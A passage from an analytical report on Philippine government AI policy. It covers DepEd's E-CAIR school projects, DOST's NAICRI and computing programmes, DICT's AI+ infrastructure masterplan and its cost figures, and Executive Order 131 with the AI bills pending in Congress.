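| SALIKSEEK | Answer questions from DepEd data with generative AI | With DepEd's planning and computing offices |
| SIGLA | Screen children for stunting and low weight | Pilot in Metro Manila schools |
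| SABAY | Screen for learning and speech difficulties | Not specified |
| LIGTAS | Map natural hazards at schools | Prototype due by the end of 2025 |
| PAARAL | Analyse subsidies for private schooling | Not among the projects listed |

In April the two departments said all seven tools would roll out in June. At least two, SIGLA and LIGTAS, were still at the pilot or prototype stage three months after the planned rollout.

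The projects vary widely in how much AI they need. TALINO is mainly a map of what schools lack. LIGTAS combines satellite images with data from DepEd and the weather agency to estimate each school's exposure to floods, landslides and extreme heat, and compares these risks with pupils' reading levels so that officials can see where bad weather might harm learning most.

PAARAL's staff used public location and road data to build a network of schools and measure how far students would have to travel to each one. They then examined the government vouchers that help senior high school students attend private schools. Bundoc told a forum that the government think tank PIDS helped to organise that students had to pay an average of 20,000 pesos themselves, on top of a 9,000-peso subsidy (PIDS, 2025). If these figures cover the full cost, the voucher pays for less than a third of it. This finding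 is useful for setting the value of vouchers, whether or not the analysis needed much AI.

The clearest measured results come from DepEd's year-end account in December 2025. According to GMA News' *DepEd uses AI to fix data, leadership gaps*, 4,410 people passed the principals' exam that year, and DepEd estimated savings of about 5 million pesos. The number of passes does not by itself show that DUNONG worked, because it also depends on the candidates and the pass mark. The savings are more relevant, since one purpose of the system was to reduce the cost of outsourcing the exam. They equal about a seventh of the 35 million pesos a year implied by Pascual's budget for CAIR.

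DepEd said of SIGLA that cleaning up children's health records had halved the time teachers spent typing in data, from 3.75 hours a year to 1.87. The saving is less than three minutes a week over a 40-week school year, though Manila Bulletin's *Inside DepEd's AI initiative* (2025) points out that it adds up across thousands of schools. The saving came from better records and does not show how accurately the tool identifies malnourished children. Errors matter because a child whom the software wrongly passes as healthy could miss out on extra meals.

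SALIKSEEK is supposed to cut the time it takes to find education data "from weeks to seconds". This may well be true for simple questions whose answers are already in a database. It would be more informative to know how often its answers are right and how many officials use it. The figures given here all come from DepEd, which has an interest in showing that its new centre works.

DepEd expected more money for E-CAIR in 2026 and planned to take its projects to more regions. In January it announced that the centre's tools for teaching, assessment and school management would be piloted that year (Daily Tribune, 2026). In February it presented its plans for expanding AI in schools at an international summit in New Delhi, in a session on moving from pilots to whole school systems (DepEd, 2026). In April Angara still described the main aim as less paperwork and better use of resources, according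 to Daily Tribune's *DepEd rolls out AI-driven reforms to streamline school operations, target education gaps* (2026).

### What survived from the original plan

The centre kept more of its team than of its original purpose when it moved. Legara, Ibañez, Minoza and Bundoc were all working at E-CAIR in 2025, so at least four of the six people DTI named at the launch stayed on. The centre still employs its own data scientists, who work on practical problems in computer vision, language processing and mapping, much as DTI intended in 2021. It also still provides training. Of the five research priorities Monterola gave, disaster management continues in LIGTAS, and a small part of the healthcare work continues in SIGLA, though only for schools.

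DTI planned supercomputers, a national data centre and a research cloud, but shared computing never came close to that scale. DTI gave DepEd ten computers. DOST now has a better claim to the role of providing shared computing, as its own centre, NAICRI, also covers advanced computing, according to DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program* (2026). There is also no sign at E-CAIR of the planned startup incubator, regulatory sandbox or research hub for multinationals.

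The most important loss is research for industry. In June 2025, Ibañez's slides still listed improving "industry competitiveness" as the centre's mission and attracting multinational companies as part of its vision. But none of the centre's seven projects was for a manufacturer, a farm or a call centre. Companies can donate to schools through TALINO, but this does not get them help with their own data.

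The move probably made the centre more useful in the short term. Six people could not have done much for the country's small firms, most of which did not use AI. At DepEd they have one large client with a lot of data and many repetitive tasks. It is hard to say how much industrial research the country lost, because CAIR had hardly begun any. Still, small firms need the help as much as they did in 2021. At the April 2025 handover, DTI said that it planned to explore AI tools for them, but the team it had hired to do that work was moving to DepEd.

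## The science and ICT departments' strategies and budgets

DOST was already paying for AI research while DTI was looking for money for a research centre. DOST put 1.4 billion pesos into the field from 2018 to 2024, according to Market Monitor's *Government putting in over P2.6-B for AI projects*, or about 200 million pesos a year. This is the same amount DTI failed to get for its centre. DOST also had its own AI framework for 2019 to 2029, covering infrastructure, skills, research and partnerships, so the 2021 roadmap was probably not the government's only AI plan.

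### DOST's computers and software

DOST's main computing facility for researchers is the Computing and Archiving Research Environment (COARE), which its Advanced Science and Technology Institute (ASTI) set up in 2014. Students and researchers can use it for free. According to DOST-ASTI's *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026), COARE has a supercomputer for heavy calculations, virtual machines that people use over the internet, and storage for research data. So when DTI proposed a research cloud in the 2021 roadmap, a modest version had already existed for seven years.

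Newsbytes.PH's *DOST activates NAICRI to anchor PH national AI strategy* (2026) reports that use of COARE's graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, rose 54% between 2020 and early 2026 and more than doubled in the last year of that period. If both figures measure the same thing, use had fallen to about three-quarters of its 2020 level or lower before it picked up, so the growth is quite recent.

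In February 2025 DOST launched a larger programme called Advancing Computing, Analytics, Big Data, and Artificial Intelligence in the Philippines (ACABAI-PH). ASTI leads it, and DOST's institutes for textiles, nutrition and forest products each develop tools for their own fields. The forest products institute, for example, is developing software that identifies wood under a microscope, so that officers can catch illegal loggers. ASTI is training a camera system on Manila traffic, because the sensors now in the roads miss motorcycles and tricycles. After a year most of this work was at the prototype stage, and ASTI planned to pilot the traffic system in the second year.

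ASTI also runs DIMER, an online library of AI models that agencies and companies can reuse, and iTANONG, which lets officials put questions to government databases in English, Filipino or a mixture of the two. iTANONG either turns the question into a database query or finds relevant passages in documents and writes an answer from them. DepEd's research centre built SALIKSEEK to do much the same with education data. DOST says it wants to end this kind of duplication, though there may be good reasons for having two systems.

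The most advanced project is a weather forecasting system that ASTI and the weather agency built with Atmo, an American company. It has been in use since 2024. DOST says it produces a forecast in 15 minutes instead of three hours and looks 14 days ahead instead of two. A 14-day forecast is only useful if it is accurate, and DOST's launch material gives no error rates.

DOST has trained many more people than DTI's small centre could have. Market Monitor puts the total for two of DOST's data science and AI programmes at over 49,000, but it is unclear how many finished a course. In April 2025 the science secretary, Renato Solidum, announced measures to improve completion rates, such as asking trainees to plan, before enrolling, how they would use AI.

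### NAIS-PH

NAIS-PH began with an AI think tank, which the National Innovation Council approved on 26 March 2025 to examine the country's AI capabilities and inform later policy, according to DEPDev. President Marcos asked DOST to lead it. Solidum presented a proposed strategy on 30 April, and Marcos approved it on 20 May.

That is very little time for a comprehensive study. DOST was probably working from existing plans, since the strategy's phases run from 2024 to 2028, starting the year before the president's instruction. The Presidential Communications Office's *PBBM* does mention consultations with experts, agencies, companies and universities.

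Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy* lists the strategy's five parts as infrastructure, workforce, innovation, data governance and policy, and AI deployment. The first four correspond closely to the four dimensions of DTI's roadmaps, and deployment is the main addition. DOST's most specific target, under infrastructure, is a 26-fold increase in high-performance computing power by 2028, with a national computing centre and smaller sites in the regions. Solidum gave neither the starting capacity nor the cost in that speech, so it is hard to judge how ambitious the target is.

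DOST also planned to take on some of the work that DTI's centre had just given up. DOST's regional offices would promote AI to small firms, and a matchmaking service would connect local industries with suitable tools.

Neither DOST nor the palace mentioned NAISR 2.0 when announcing the new strategy, NAIS-PH, and there is no sign that the government formally withdrew the older document. The Philippine contact point still submitted NAISR 2.0 to the OECD's policy database in April 2026. In practice, though, NAIS-PH took over most of its subject matter and gave DTI a smaller role. DOST leads research, DICT leads infrastructure, and CHED and DepEd handle talent. DTI is responsible for commercialising research, a role it received shortly after deciding to hand its data scientists to DepEd.

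This division is clearer than the one in the 2021 roadmap. The strategy is also close to the single one that Uy and colleagues had asked for, except that Marcos approved it at a cabinet-level meeting rather than by executive order. The palace announced no budget with it. Solidum later named five standards for judging every project under the strategy: sovereignty, security, safety, sustainability and skills. These are too general to measure anything without further indicators.

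The palace's announcement also cited the country's rise from 65th to 56th place in the consultancy Oxford Insights' 2024 Government AI Readiness Index. The rise came before NAIS-PH, so NAIS-PH cannot have caused it.

### NAICRI and the plans for N-CAIR

DOST opened NAICRI on 26 February 2026. Solidum called the country's earlier AI efforts "opportunistic, rather than orchestrated", saying there had been capable researchers and promising projects but no institution to align them. Franz de Leon, the head of ASTI, made a similar point about projects that depended on temporary funding or particular teams. Neither singled out DTI, but both of its roadmaps had promised a national centre to solve this problem.

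NAICRI's three functions are to coordinate research, provide shared computing, and run platforms that other agencies can use. It covers some of what DTI wanted from N-CAIR.

| Planned for N-CAIR in 2021 | NAICRI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers and a research cloud | COARE, which already existed |
| A national data centre for agencies, universities and companies | GATES, a programme that combines DOST's own datasets |
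| Full-time scientists doing basic research | Coordination of research at other institutions |
| Help for small firms with their own data | Training and ready-made AI models |
| Private-sector leadership | Leadership by DOST |
| A startup incubator and a regulatory sandbox | Not among its three functions |

The largest overlap is in computing. NAICRI started with machines, software and users, while DTI would have had to buy or build nearly everything for N-CAIR, so DOST had a much better chance of opening a working centre. But because NAICRI started with existing resources, the launch itself added little capacity. At the event, Solidum still named limited computing power as one of the country's main constraints, and DOST planned to survey the country's AI computing within 30 days. According to Marfal, De Leon asked partners in Southeast Asia to "help us scale compute capacity".

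DOST presents NAICRI as an institution that will outlast individual projects and changes of government, but its evidence for this is weak so far. DOST set up the centre under ACABAI-PH, whose core project runs for three years, and the launch page gives no founding law, budget or staff numbers. CAIR lost its place at DTI within a year because a new trade secretary had other priorities. A future science secretary could likewise remove NAICRI from DOST, although a centre built around ASTI's own computers would be harder to give away.

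DepEd still has E-CAIR and describes NAICRI as complementing its own work, according to Manila Bulletin's *DepEd promotes safe, responsible AI in Philippine schools with NAICRI launch* (2026). The Philippines planned one national AI centre in 2021 and now has two government centres, neither of them mainly for industry. Solidum said at the launch that the 15% of businesses with advanced AI were concentrated in cities and among larger firms. Shared supercomputers will do little for most of the remaining firms, which need help choosing and using ordinary AI tools.

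### DICT's infrastructure masterplan

For connectivity, the 2021 roadmap relied on DICT's existing broadband and free Wi-Fi programmes. In 2026, DICT produced a much broader plan covering data centres, electricity, networks and digital skills. News reports put its cost at $12 billion in June and $34.4 billion in September, with both figures referring to the same plan at different stages.

The June version was the Philippines AI+ Infrastructure Masterplan 2033. A cabinet committee approved it on 3 June and sent it to the Economy and Development Council, which Marcos chairs. Newsbytes.PH's *PH masterplan for AI targets up to $12B in investments, 500K jobs* (2026) reported that DICT expected up to $12 billion in private investment, more than 500,000 jobs and a GDP boost of up to 12%. After the council approved the plan, DICT launched it on 8 September as a roadmap for 2026 to 2033. DICT had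 developed it with the Asian Development Bank, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT rolls out 8-year AI infra roadmap, eyes $34.4-billion investments* (2026).

The total grew mainly because DICT was counting more things. The June figure covered only private money. The September figure also includes public money and $18.2 billion for connectivity and energy projects that were already under way, as Zapanta (2026), in *PH sets $34-B plan to catch up in AI race*, reported. Zapanta gives the public and private shares of the total and of the new investment, and subtracting one from the other gives the shares of the existing projects:

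| | Existing projects | New investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | $7.2 billion | $6.3 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Private | $11 billion | $10 billion | $21 billion |
| Total | $18.2 billion | $16.3 billion | $34.4 billion |

The totals differ slightly because of rounding. If the $12 billion in June meant new private investment, the comparable figure in September is $10 billion. In that case, the amount the plan required from private investors did not grow over the summer and may have shrunk.

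The largest item is AI computing and data centres, at $14.6 billion. DICT wants up to 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2033, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Polvorosa's warning about expensive electricity matters much more at this scale, because power is one of a data centre's main running costs and investors can build elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

The jobs figure also needs caution. Half a million jobs from $12 billion would mean one job for every $24,000 invested, which is very little for an industry that spends most of its money on buildings and machines. Data centres employ few people once they are running, so most of the jobs would have to come from construction or from other businesses that use the new infrastructure. The 12% gain in GDP matches Kearney's 2020 estimate for AI adoption across the economy, a gain that data centres alone would not produce.

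Henry Aguda, the ICT secretary, said at the launch that the country ranked high on policy and regulation and that "what we lack is infrastructure". He was answering economists who feared that the Philippines would miss the AI boom. The research firm Capital Economics had found that the country was benefiting little from global AI investment and was poorly placed to gain from using AI. The masterplan mainly addresses the lack of benefit from investment. A company in Cebu can already rent computing power from a data centre abroad, so a new one in Luzon may not make it more likely to use AI.

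### What has been spent and what is only planned

DOST's figures also grew quickly. In 2025 Solidum spoke of more than 2.6 billion pesos for AI projects in areas such as health, education, transport and disaster management. In November that year DOST was "looking to invest" over 9.9 billion pesos in a wider range of work, including farming, industry, workforce training and data centres. DOST gave no end date for either sum and did not say whether the 9.9 billion includes the 2.6 billion, so adding them could count some money twice.

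| Amount | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion pesos | DOST's AI research, 2018–2024 | Spent, by DOST's account |
| 2.6 billion pesos | DOST's AI projects, as announced in 2025 | Planned |
| 9.9 billion pesos | A wider set of DOST projects, including data centres | Planned |
| $7.2 billion | Public share of existing connectivity and energy projects | Covered by existing programmes |
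| $6.3 billion | New public investment in DICT's masterplan, to 2033 | Needed |
| $11 billion | Private share of existing connectivity and energy projects | Covered by existing programmes |
| $10 billion | New private investment in DICT's masterplan, to 2033 | Hoped for |

Neither department tied its new plans to money appropriated by Congress in the annual budget. The 1.4 billion pesos is the only sum in the table that the government clearly describes as past spending on AI. Even the "existing" projects in DICT's plan may still require years of work and spending.

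The $6.3 billion in new public investment is the hardest part to believe. At the September 2026 exchange rate, it was about 390 billion pesos, or nearly 50 billion a year over eight years. The government's total research budget in 2024 was 18.2 billion pesos. The money would not have to come from research, because infrastructure has its own, much larger budget lines, but DICT would need Congress to keep providing it well after Marcos leaves office in 2028.

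### UNESCO and the business advisers

UNESCO gave DOST an assessment of the country's readiness for AI on 28 November 2025. UNESCO had held workshops with officials, academics and companies in Manila, Cebu and Davao since November 2023. The assessment measures how well a country is prepared to use AI ethically, unlike the Oxford Insights index of government services.

Solidum welcomed the report and said the government would work with others to make the country ready for AI. DOST said the findings could support the development of NAIS-PH and that it would next use a second UNESCO tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment. DOST did not name any recommendations it had accepted. Marcos had already approved the strategy six months before UNESCO delivered the report.

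The Private Sector Advisory Council, a group of business leaders that Marcos set up in 2022, asked him at a meeting on 5 August 2026 for a task force to deal with the fragmented implementation of AI projects, according to *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce* (Esguerra, 2026). Sabin Aboitiz, who leads the council and the Aboitiz group, said the country already had a strategy and should now focus on carrying it out. The council also proposed giving CHED 650 million pesos from an existing higher education fund for AI courses from 2027.

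These complaints came more than a year after NAIS-PH assigned each department its role, so the assignments had evidently not solved the coordination problem. Marcos acted on the problem three months later.

### Executive Order 131 and the bills in Congress

Marcos signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026. It adopts a national framework for governing AI and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council, which reports directly to the president. The executive secretary, the president's most senior aide, chairs the council, and the secretary of DEPDev, the planning department, is vice chair, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council* (2026).

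The choice of chair matters because DTI, DOST and DICT had each written a plan that depended on the others. The executive secretary speaks for the president and has a better chance of settling disputes between departments than any single department does. DTI's 2021 proposal for a council did not name a chair.

According to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026), the council's job is to coordinate, facilitate and supervise the framework and the government's other AI initiatives. That remit is broad enough to include NAIS-PH, NAICRI and DICT's masterplan. Palace press officer Claire Castro said Marcos wanted "a unified direction and clear governance", as translated by Docot in *Castro* (2026). The order therefore seems to add a layer of supervision above the existing strategies without merging them.

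Newsbytes.PH lists four parts of the framework: ethical principles, standards and assurance, policy tools based on risk, and supporting resources. "Assurance" generally means checking that an AI system works as its makers claim, and a risk-based approach puts stricter demands on more dangerous uses. According to tfa.ph's *Governance framework on AI soon out–DepDev* (2026), DEPDev had been consulting on a draft since at least April, when undersecretary Rosemarie Edillon said the framework would also promote access to data and protect privacy.

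BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov’t to issue EO on AI regulation* reported that a research office of the House of Representatives had recommended such an order in February 2025, with a council to coordinate the government's work until Congress passed a law. Fulcrum had criticised the government for acting neither through laws nor through executive policy. The order provides an executive policy and gives the government a common framework, but only Congress can appropriate money for the council or create new penalties for companies, and a later president can revoke the order.

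DPEX Network's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* counts about 40 AI bills in the House and seven in the Senate. Several would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence, a different body from the one Marcos set up. Its members would be experts, such as an AI researcher, an ethicist, a public health specialist and a human rights advocate. The council would advise on policy and write a code of ethics for developers. A separate AI Board would investigate violations and impose fines, according to MEXC's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a repost of an article by the news site Rappler.

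The Senate bill would put the council under DOST and the House bills would put it under DICT, which would revive the rivalry between departments that the executive order is meant to settle. The bills would also give people rights that are in no DTI roadmap, such as notice that an AI system is in use and access to a human if the system makes a mistake. The House versions add separation pay for workers who lose their jobs to AI, with the amount rising with years of service.
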